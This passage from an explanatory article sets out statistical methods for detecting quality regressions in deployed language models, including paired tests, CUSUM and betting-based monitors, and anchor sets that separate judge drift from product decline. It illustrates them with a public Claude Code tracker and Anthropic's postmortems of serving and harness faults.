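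They applied this to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, running each question 24 times. Reducing the model's context window from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6%, with the smallest p-value that 100,000 sign flips can produce. An 8-bit cache lowered accuracy by 0.16 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.39.

The method also works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as ratings from 1 to 5. In an evaluation that measured how closely answers matched known correct ones, 4-bit weights lowered the average score from 59.2% to 55.3%. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.00001. Converting each score to a pass or fail first raised the p-value to 0.042, because the conversion discards the size of each difference.

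### The MarginLab tracker

Users often suspect that a hosted product has got worse. The company MarginLab tests this publicly for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by running it every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems. In late January 2026, its tracker showed a baseline pass rate of 58%, compared with 54% over the previous 30 days (655 runs) and 50% on the latest day. The tracker marked the 30-day drop as statistically significant.

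The daily figure means little. With 50 runs and a true rate of 58%, the 95% margin of error is 13.7 points, so a result of 50% is unremarkable. For 655 runs the margin is 3.8 points, and a drop of 4 points just exceeds it, with a two-sided p-value of 0.04. But this treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline also came from about 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.58 × 0.42/655 + 0.54 × 0.46/655) = 2.7 points.

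The 95% interval for the drop then runs from −1.4 to 9.4 points, and the p-value is 0.14. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the tracker, copied on the site frontpage, objected that MarginLab described computing intervals around each pass rate when it needed an interval around the difference. The objection is correct. On these figures, the tracker had not established a decline, but it had not ruled out a large one either.

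The 655 runs may also not be independent. If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, it ran each of them about 13 times. If the agent always solved 20 of the tasks, never solved 12, and solved the other 18 half the time, its average would be 58%, and its daily score would vary with a standard deviation of only 4.2 points, compared with 7.0 for independent runs. The usual formula would therefore overstate the noise in a comparison on those 50 tasks. It would also understate the uncertainty about coding in general, because 50 tasks are a small sample of programming work however often they are run. Comparing each task's pass rate in the two periods with the sign-flip test would account for both the repeats and the uncertain baseline. In the same discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

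The tracker later moved to a newer model, Opus 4.6. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change required for statistical significance as 13.8 percentage points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These thresholds still seem to treat the baseline as exact. Even with an exact baseline, the pass rate that gives 13.8 points for 50 runs would give 5.2 for 350 and 2.6 for 1,400, both higher than the listed thresholds. If the baseline also came from 1,400 runs, the threshold for 1,400 runs should be about 3.7 points.

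The newer tracker also reports tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. These can show when an agent still solves the tasks but needs more steps.

Even a well-established drop would not show that the model had changed. MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the newest model, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so the harness and the model can change together. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's models scored between 4% and 25% higher in OpenAI's own coding program than in a plain command-line harness. An Anthropic engineer wrote in the January discussion that the company had rolled back a harness fault on January 28, two days after it was introduced, but a fault that brief can explain only a small part of a monthly decline. Measuring the whole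 product is useful to users because they experience the combined result, but finding the cause of a drop requires changing one component at a time.

### Building a regression suite

An operator can't rely on public trackers for its own product. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* points out that public benchmarks don't cover a company's own code, conventions or safety rules, and that their solutions leak into training data over time. The operator needs a regression suite, a fixed set of its own tasks that it runs before adopting a new model, prompt or harness.

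The suite should report a separate score for each kind of task, because a single total can hide a large drop in one of them. In Commey's prompt experiment, for example, generic rules made Qwen 2.5's answers from documents much worse. The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30 for each task.

| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full new system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
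| Answers from documents | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Instruction following | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

Both the generic rules and the full new prompt would leave a shop much worse off if its assistant answers from a policy document. In the totals, though, the generic rules do almost no harm and the full new prompt is a clear improvement.

The McNemar test is useful here even without the answers to individual questions. When the score on documents fell from 26 to 9, at most four cases could have improved, because only four had failed before. The weakest possible evidence for a real drop is therefore 21 cases getting worse and four getting better, which still gives a p-value below 0.0005. With another model, Llama 3, the full new prompt lowered the score from 19 to 16. The strongest possible evidence in that case is three cases getting worse and none getting better, which gives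 a p-value of (½)³, or 0.125, so thirty cases are too few to show whether that drop was real.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to adopt an update. The operator writes down what the outputs must do (a "production contract"), groups its test tasks by the risk they cover, and sets a threshold for each group. If any group misses its threshold, the operator reviews the update before adopting it. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce valid JSON every time, and cause no security violations.

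The test covered seven Claude models and 25 prompts, with each prompt run three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output did not. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data fields. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only.

One of their findings is less convincing. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they think suggests an undisclosed change by the provider. But a model that passes a test 80% of the time will pass it four times in a row 41% of the time, so a later failure is not surprising. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

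A fixed threshold is unreliable when the true pass rate is close to it. With 100 tasks, requiring a pass rate above 95% would block a version whose true rate is 96% about 37% of the time, and admit one whose true rate is 94% about 28% of the time. Testing many groups separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is 40%. Requiring a p-value below 0.5% in each group lowers this chance to about 5% but misses more real declines.

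Commey's minimum for any application is a test set that covers each kind of request, explicit pass criteria, recorded versions of the prompt and model, and a sample of results that people have checked. For an assistant that answers from documents, Commey adds questions that the documents can't answer, and separate scores for finding the right document and for using it correctly. An agent also needs multi-step tasks, including some where a tool fails and the agent has to recover. The operator should store every old reply with its score, since the paired test needs both. If the old version is still available, the operator should also run it again to see how many scores change between runs of the same version.

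Commey recommends a suite of 50 to 200 cases, which can detect only large regressions. If two versions disagree on 10 of 100 tasks, the new version has to do worse on at least nine of those ten for a p-value below 5%, a net drop of 8 points. With 20 disagreements among 200 tasks, it has to do worse on at least 15, a net drop of 5 points. A small suite is still good at catching broken formats and similar failures that affect many tasks at once. To detect a decline of one or two points, the operator needs a larger set that it runs less often.

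### How large a drop matters

A statistically significant drop is probably real, but it may be too small for users to notice. The 70B model with an 8-bit cache lost 0.29 percentage points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.6. For a service with 100,000 requests a month that resemble the benchmark questions, this would mean about 290 more wrong answers a month. A company might accept that in return for cheaper serving, and Kübler and colleagues say that a slightly worse model can still be worth using.

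The opposite mistake is to adopt a change because the test found no significant drop. If the shop had used only 100 questions, with six answers getting worse and four getting better, the drop would again be 2 points, but the p-value would be 0.38 and the 95% interval would run from a 4-point improvement to an 8-point decline. The operator should decide before the test how large a drop it can tolerate, and adopt the change only if the whole interval lies below that limit. With a limit of 3 points, even the shop's 1,000-question test would not justify adopting the new version, because its interval reaches 4 points.

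A count of right and wrong answers also weights all errors equally. Suppose the new version adds the missing section citation to 40 replies but gets the return period wrong in 30 others that the old version got right. The total score rises by 10 tasks. But if the operator assigns a penalty of 1 to a missing citation and 20 to a wrong return period, the total penalty rises by 560. The sign-flip test works on these penalties just as it does on scores.

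A benchmark's scoring rule may also fail to measure what users need. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They would have rejected many that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The possible reasons included poor code quality and breaking other parts of the program. A new version could therefore gain several points on the automatic tests without producing any more code that the maintainers would accept.

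## Continuous monitoring and telling a worse system from a changed judge

A before-and-after comparison works when the operator knows that something has changed. Many changes happen without notice, so operators also score live traffic continuously and watch for drops. When scores drop, the operator has to work out whether the drop is more than chance variation, and whether the product got worse or the judge began to score differently.

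### What can drift

Drift is a change over time that alters measured quality. Xie notes that in a deployed language model it can come from the prompts, the users, the retrieved documents, the tools, the model or the rules on refusals. For the online shop's assistant, the main sources look like this:

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | After Christmas, more customers ask about opened goods | More bad replies if the assistant handles these questions badly |
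| Model | The provider updates the model behind the same name | Better on some questions, worse on others |
| Harness | A developer shortens the system prompt | The same |
| Retrieved documents | The shop changes its policy but not the document | Replies that used to be right are now wrong |
| Judge | The judge's provider updates it | The scores move, but the replies are as good as before |

A change in the mix of requests can raise the error rate while the assistant stays the same. Suppose again that 2% of replies to routine questions are bad, and 32% of replies about opened goods. If questions about opened goods go from 10% to 20% of traffic, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 8%. Customers get more bad replies, but undoing the latest model update would not help. A change in the mix can also hide a decline in the assistant. If the two error rates rise to 3% and 36% while questions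 about opened goods fall from 10% to 5% of traffic, the overall rate drops from 5% to about 4.7%. An operator should therefore track the error rate for each kind of request separately.

Some monitors look only at the texts and raise an alarm when they differ from earlier ones, which doesn't show that anything got worse. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, along with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The monitors detected the update, but it was mostly an improvement, so automatically undoing every detected change would have removed the better model. The new drafts were more concise, the doctors restructured them less often, and many doctors reported that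 medication details were more precise.

Conversely, when the shop's policy changes but its document doesn't, the error rate rises and a monitor of the texts raises no alert.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A significance test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has that rate if the operator runs it once. If the operator repeats it after every new result and acts the first time the test is significant, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Successive tests share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly than it would with separate data, but it keeps growing.

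*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies of a treatment with no effect. Checking up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave a false positive in 37.6% of them. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times. Standard methods wrongly ranked one model above another in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with under 4% for a single planned check. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) explains that someone who keeps collecting data and testing at a fixed cutoff will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 100%, though it may take an extremely long time.

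A rolling window, which tests only the most recent results, is worse because old data drop out, so each full window is in effect a new test. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty windows with no overlap have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Li applied a rolling z-test, an ordinary test of whether an average has moved, to a judge's scores and repeated it with every new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

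*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that repeated checking is hard to recognise from the data afterwards, so a chart with one significant drop is weak evidence unless the reader knows how often someone checked the data.

Fixed thresholds have a similar problem when there is little data each day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census records whose distribution never changed. One of them, the population stability index, sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with a reference. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days. Fifty records put only about five in each bin, so the shares vary a lot by chance.

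### Cumulative sums

Change-point detection is a family of methods for finding the moment when a stream of data changes. The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known one, CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the results exceed an allowance k:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

xₜ is 1 if output t is a failure and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long good period doesn't leave a negative total that would hide a later decline.

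Suppose the normal failure rate is 5% and the operator wants to catch a rise to 15%. A natural allowance is 0.10, halfway between them, so each failure adds 0.9 to the total and each success subtracts 0.1. At a failure rate of 5% the total tends to drift back to zero, and at 15% it tends to climb. With a threshold of h = 2, the alarm comes on average about 29 outputs after the rise. Without a rise, it still comes after about 300 outputs on average, which statisticians call the average run length to a false alarm. A service with 100,000 outputs a month would have over 300 false alarms a month, so it would need a higher threshold, which would delay the detection of a real rise.

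The Page–Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM that compares each result with the average so far instead of a fixed target. Both methods need a threshold, which operators usually set by running the test on data known to contain no change. A threshold set for one system may not work for another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 changed conversations with Llama 3 70B within 33 turns, and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. This was partly because the rule averaged over so many turns that it could not raise an alarm until six turns after the change.

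### Betting against a promised failure rate

Another remedy is an anytime-valid test, which remains valid however often the operator checks the results and whenever the operator stops. The simplest kind works like a series of bets against a claim.

Suppose a supplier promises that at most 5% of outputs fail. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that each output will fail. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.95, and each success multiplies it by 0.95. The operator rejects the promise once the wealth reaches 20. A failure, two successes and another failure would take the wealth from 1 to 1.95, 1.85, 1.76 and then 3.43. Five failures in a row, starting from 1, would take it past 20.

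If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is

0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975 + 0.9025 = 1,

so the expected wealth stays at 1 however many outputs the operator checks. If the failure rate is lower, the expected wealth shrinks. The typical wealth shrinks even at 5%. After 100 outputs with exactly five failures it is 0.22, and only rare streaks of failures keep the average at 1.

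Ville's inequality guarantees that if the wealth starts at 1, can never go below zero and can't be expected to grow at any step, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the operator stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. The average wealth over all possible histories still can't exceed 1, but it would if more than one history in 20 reached 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the monitor's whole life.

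If the true failure rate is 15%, the wealth grows. Because it grows by multiplication, its speed depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier:

g = 0.15 × ln 1.95 + 0.85 × ln 0.95 = 0.100 − 0.044 = 0.0566

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives the approximate number of outputs needed as ln(1/α)/g, where α is the permitted false alarm rate. Here it is ln 20/0.0566, or about 53. Eight failures in 53 outputs bring the wealth to 20.8. The true average is between 53 and 65 because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

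The size of the bet determines which declines the operator can catch. The multiplier is 1 + λ(x − 0.05), where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ sets the size of the bet. The example uses λ = 1. If the true failure rate is 7%, the supplier has broken the promise, but this bet is too large and the wealth tends to shrink. A smaller bet, with multipliers of about 1.40 and 0.979, would detect the 7% rate, but only after about 800 outputs. An operator who doesn't know what size of decline to expect can place several bets at once and use their average wealth, which has the same guarantee.

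The guarantee requires that the chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 5%, but the outputs don't have to be independent. Because errors cluster within conversations, an operator who bets on every reply can get a false alarm even if the overall rate is 5%. Betting on one randomly chosen reply per conversation largely avoids this.

Anytime-valid tests also give up some power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that at a sample size fixed in advance, they can't beat the best test designed for that size. In the six-model simulation in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, an anytime-valid test erred in 1.6% of runs, less than a third of the 5% it was allowed. For a monitor that runs indefinitely, an anytime-valid test is usually worth the lost power, because the alternative is an unknown false alarm rate.

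Operators can combine these bets with a judge by using prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a question-answering model whose error rate exceeded the set limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 500 and a baseline monitor at step 530, so the gain was modest and both delays were long.

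A very accurate judge can slow such a test down if the operator uses it to decide which outputs people should score. The usual advice is to skip most cases where the judge is confident. But each human score on those cases then has to stand for many unscored ones, so a single confident mistake could wipe out the wealth. The operator has to keep every bet small to guard against such a mistake, even if it never occurs. Zhou, Xie and Liu found that the usual allocation needed more human scores as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their alternative makes each case's chance of being scored by a person at least proportional to how far the truth could fall below the judge's prediction.

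### Restarting the bets

A betting test that has run through a long good period reacts slowly. After 1,000 outputs with a failure rate of exactly 5%, the wealth in the example is typically about 0.0000002. If the rate then jumps to 15%, the wealth needs about 320 outputs to reach 20 instead of 53. The solution is to restart from 1 whenever the wealth falls below 1:

Mₜ = max(1, Mₜ₋₁) × multiplier

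This is CUSUM with multiplication in place of addition. A related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, starts a new bet at every output and adds up the wealth from all the bets. With unlimited restarts, some streak will eventually cause a false alarm, so the guarantee now limits only how often false alarms occur. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, they come at least 1,000 outputs apart on average, and detecting the rise to 15% takes roughly 120 outputs. Raising the threshold to 10,000 makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds only about 40 outputs to the delay.

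All of this assumes that the operator knows what to count. The hospital study shows how to bet on changes that nobody has named in advance. At each step, a program guesses from the texts so far what has changed and turns the guess into a score. It then compares the next text's score with the average score of a fixed set of earlier texts. The wealth grows only if the guess also holds for the new text, so wrong guesses don't add to the false alarm rate. The guarantee strictly holds only as the set of earlier texts grows large, but 30 were enough in the experiments.

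In one test, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed yes/no questions about the reviews and soon found one about ambience. This monitor detected the change faster than one given a description of it in advance, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of writing a good description. In the hospital, where the update changed the whole structure of the notes, numerical representations of the texts worked better than questions. The hospital's AI team still found the questions more useful because they pointed to what had changed.

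### Deciding whether the product or the judge changed

When a strong judge's scores fall, a change in the judge would explain the drop as well as a worse product would. Li's monitor uses a cheap judge to score every output and a strong judge to score a sample. To tell the two explanations apart, it also keeps an anchor set, a fixed collection of old outputs that people have scored, and the strong judge regularly rescores one of them. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores moves, the judge has changed.

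The monitor runs two sets of bets. The main set bets that the quality of new outputs has fallen. The anchor set has a bet in each direction, that the judge has become more lenient or stricter. The verdict depends on which alarm comes first and on a waiting period W:

- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed as far as the monitor can tell.
- If the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or no more than W outputs after it, the judge has changed.
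- If the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W outputs, the product has got worse.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so the main alarm can sound first. An operator who acted on it immediately would mistakenly conclude that the product had gotten worse.

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 assistant replies and 1,498 summaries, all rated by humans. For each condition, Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. In the main configuration, the strong judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored 30% of new outputs and, after every fifth output, one of 200 anchors.

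| What changed | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Identified in 60 of 60 | Identified in 50 of 60 |
| Judge given a stricter prompt, W = 300 | Identified in 110 of 120 | Identified in 120 of 120 |
| Product worse in one topic | Identified in 41 of 60 | Identified in 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 2 false alarms in 60 | 2 false alarms in 60 |

The new judge was slightly more lenient, raising most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor never flagged the product as the cause, but it could hardly have done so, because its main bets detect only falling scores. The alarm took about 500 outputs to trigger. Excluding alarms that came before the change lowers the rate for assistant replies from 100% to 97%. A Page–Hinkley test with a calibrated threshold detected the same change in only 8% of streams.

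The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowered most scores on the assistant replies by 0.04 to 0.15, which also set off the main alarm. With a waiting period of 50 outputs, the monitor wrongly reported that the product had worsened in 29 of 120 streams. Waiting 300 outputs reduced this to 10. The prompt lowered scores more on the summaries, so the anchors showed the change sooner and there were no mistakes.

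Half of the 120 streams also contained a real decline in the product. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those streams because scores from a changed judge can't establish anything about the product. That reasoning is sound, but an operator who reads "judge" as an all-clear for the product would miss the decline. The operator has to correct or replace the judge and then check the product again.

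The anchors have to reveal a changed judge before the main alarm goes off. With only 50 anchors and one scored after every 20 outputs, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product on the assistant replies, and 58 of 60 on the summaries. An operator who samples new outputs more often therefore has to score anchors more often too, or wait longer before deciding what changed.

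The main configuration costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output, and a cheaper one costs 21%. At Li's prices, 100,000 outputs cost $156 with full judging, about $100 with the main configuration and about $33 with the cheaper one. The cheaper configuration normally sends 2% of outputs to the strong judge and sends more as evidence of a decline builds up, but it missed the mild decline in 95% of streams. Full judging missed it in 2% of streams, compared with 28% when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs. For a business the size of the shop, saving $56 a month is not worth missing more declines. The savings matter for services with many millions of outputs. These costs exclude having people score the anchors.

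### Faults confined to one topic

In Li's experiments, a test that pooled all topics missed the mild decline because pooling dilutes a fault confined to one topic. If a topic makes up a sixth of the traffic and its average score falls by 0.24, the overall average falls by 0.04. Li's monitor tolerates a drop of 0.05 to allow for errors in the baseline. A pooled test with the same tolerance would treat the 0.04 drop as normal, however many outputs it included.

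The cheap judge couldn't compensate, because Li chose faulty outputs that it rated highly. This test is demanding but realistic, since an operator is most likely to overlook faults that its cheap judge doesn't detect. When the strong judge scored 20% of outputs, the pooled test missed even a severe fault in 68% of streams, while the separate tests missed it in 12%.

Separate tests need a higher threshold because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With five scoring criteria and six topics there are 30 tests, so a total false alarm rate of 10% requires a threshold of 30/0.1, or 300, for each test. Five pooled tests would need a threshold of only 50. Since wealth grows by multiplication, reaching 300 takes about 46% longer than reaching 50 at the same growth rate. The extra delay is worth accepting because separate tests don't dilute a fault in one topic with results from the others. But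 the tests have to be divided in a way that matches the fault. If the assistant gets worse only in Spanish, separate tests for returns, delivery and payment would dilute the decline just as a pooled test does.

The anchor test pools all topics. If an update made the judge stricter only about code, most anchor scores would not change, and the monitor could wrongly attribute the lower scores to the product.

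### When the judge stays the same and the cases change

A judge can become less reliable without any change to its model or prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues showed this with judges that scored e-commerce conversations from 1 to 5. They measured each judge's error as the average distance between its scores and the human scores. After item 214, they abruptly changed the mix of cases, which changed the distribution of human scores. Each judge's prompt stayed fixed from item 163 to item 265, so any change in its error between those items came from the cases.

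| Judge and method used to tune its prompt | Error before the change | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, large rubric search | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, small rubric search | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4, choice of examples | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, choice of examples | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The judges that agreed best with people before the change lost the most agreement, and some of the others improved. GPT-5.4-nano with its original, untuned prompt also appears, from the reported comparisons, to have improved, with its error falling from about 0.8 to about 0.6, so the new cases were not simply harder. Tuning had probably fitted the prompts too closely to the earlier cases, although Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause. Each figure is the median of only three runs.

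A fixed anchor set would not detect this kind of judge drift. The anchors are old cases, which an unchanged judge scores as before, so the gap between its scores and the human scores stays the same. If the judge is too strict on the new cases, the main alarm goes off but the anchor check does not, so Li's rule attributes the alarm to the product. If the judge is too lenient on them, no alarm goes off, even if the product has got worse.

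To detect it, people have to keep scoring a random sample of new outputs, which the operator compares with the judge's scores on the same outputs. The old anchors are still useful, because the two comparisons together help to locate the problem:

| Gap between judge and people on old anchors | Gap on new outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The judge is still reliable, so a fall in its scores is real |
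| Changed | Changed | The judge itself has changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | The judge is the same but handles the new cases differently |
| Changed | Unchanged | The judge has changed on old kinds of case, or the old human scores are out of date |

Human scores go out of date when the standard changes. Suppose the shop extends the return period for opened electronics from 14 days to 30 and gives the judge the new policy. The judge now correctly passes replies that say 30 days, but the people who scored the anchors failed them under the old rule. The anchor alarm then falsely signals a problem with the judge. Li recommends having people rescore the anchors from time to time, and a policy change is an obvious time to do it.

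Operators can also use new human scores to decide when to revise the judge's prompt. In a small trial, Kleinkop and colleagues revised it whenever the average error over the latest 20 scored cases reached 0.4. With one tuning method, the overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when they revised it on a fixed schedule. They assumed an immediate human score for every case, which few operators have. Revising the prompt changes the judge, so the operator has to score all the anchors with the new prompt and set a new baseline before restarting the bets.

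## Cases in which checks passed while users got worse outputs

The companies that make AI models run many of these checks themselves. In three cases between April 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI later confirmed that users had received worse outputs while most of the company's own checks found nothing wrong. Information about what went wrong comes mainly from the companies' own accounts, which describe the causes in unusual detail but give few of the test results that an outsider would need to check the explanations.

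### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, main fix on September 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | Not published |
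| Likeliest token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 26, rollbacks on September 4 and 12 | Not published |

Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. A routing error sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more of these shorter requests there.

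Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose 10% of normal answers fail and 30% of misrouted ones do. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points. At 16% it rises by 3.2 points. If the operator knows the normal rate exactly, the number of scored replies it needs to detect each rise with 80% power is

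7.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0016² ≈ 276,000 and 7.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.032² ≈ 690.

The fault was therefore almost impossible to see in any average for its first three weeks. Sorting results by type of server would have made it easy to find, because about 20 misrouted replies are enough to reveal a 20-point difference. With 0.8% of replies misrouted, a random sample of 2,500 would contain about that many.

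The fault was much more obvious to the users affected, because once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. On the same assumptions, someone who made 20 requests in such a session would see six failures instead of two, while a colleague would see nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Even if the chance of misrouting were a constant 0.8%, independent for each request, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after only 45 requests.

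The second fault came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPUs, the AI chips made by Google. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token at a temperature of zero. With made-up numbers and a simplified comparison, the loss happens like this:

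1. The model calculates token probabilities in BF16. Between 0.5 and 1, the numbers that BF16 can store are 1/256 apart, so it stores a probability of 0.5990 as 0.5977.
2. The part of the chip that handles these probabilities works in the more precise FP32. To save time, the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, runs some operations in FP32, where the same probability is still 0.5990.
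3. One operation finds the highest probability, and another keeps only tokens that reach it. If the first works in FP32 and the second in BF16, the second compares 0.5977 with 0.5990.
4. The likeliest token fails the comparison and drops out.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a mismatch in their sampling code. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which exposed another fault that the workaround had been hiding. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

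If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% and the software loses the first, it chooses between the others with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A replay check, which requires the weights, would show a logit gap of at least ln(90/6), or 2.7, between the lost token and the chosen one, which is too large to be a rounding error. Repeating a failed request did not help much, because the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

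Before these deployments, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and a trial with a small share of traffic. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a wrong token may correct it after the program fails and pass the benchmark task, but the user still loses the time this takes.

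Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Its first explanation was also incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a late August notice that reported 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 and attributed it to a serving software update. Two weeks later, Anthropic said on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that detailed user reports had helped it isolate two of the faults. Reports about Opus 3 then led the company to reverse the sampling change on that model too. It also reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there.

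An operator could have found some of these faults without Anthropic's help. A program that looks for unexpected alphabets would have caught the Thai words. Operators can also buy Claude through Amazon and Google, whose services had neither of the two token faults and far less misrouting (at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's). An operator that sent the same tasks to Anthropic's API and to Amazon on the same days could have compared the scores task by task. Since both companies sold the same model, a large enough difference would have suggested a fault in the serving system.

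### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Claude Code users complained for weeks that the agent seemed forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the behavior to three changes in the harness.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown much shorter waits and slightly worse results at medium effort, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind the worse results. It had announced the change inside the program and let users switch back, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

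The second change, on March 26, was meant to reduce computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the provider has discarded its stored calculations for the conversation and has to process the whole text again, so Claude Code deleted old reasoning to shorten the text. A bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. Each deletion also changed text the provider had stored calculations for, so the provider had to redo them. Anthropic believes this recomputation is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

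The bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. MarginLab's public tracker would probably have missed the bug, because benchmark tasks don't normally pause for an hour.

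The third change, on April 16, added a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final response. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

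If the drop is 3 percentage points and the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, a paired test with 200 tasks detects it only 38% of the time. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks they contained, so the drop could be due to chance, although this is less likely because two models showed it.

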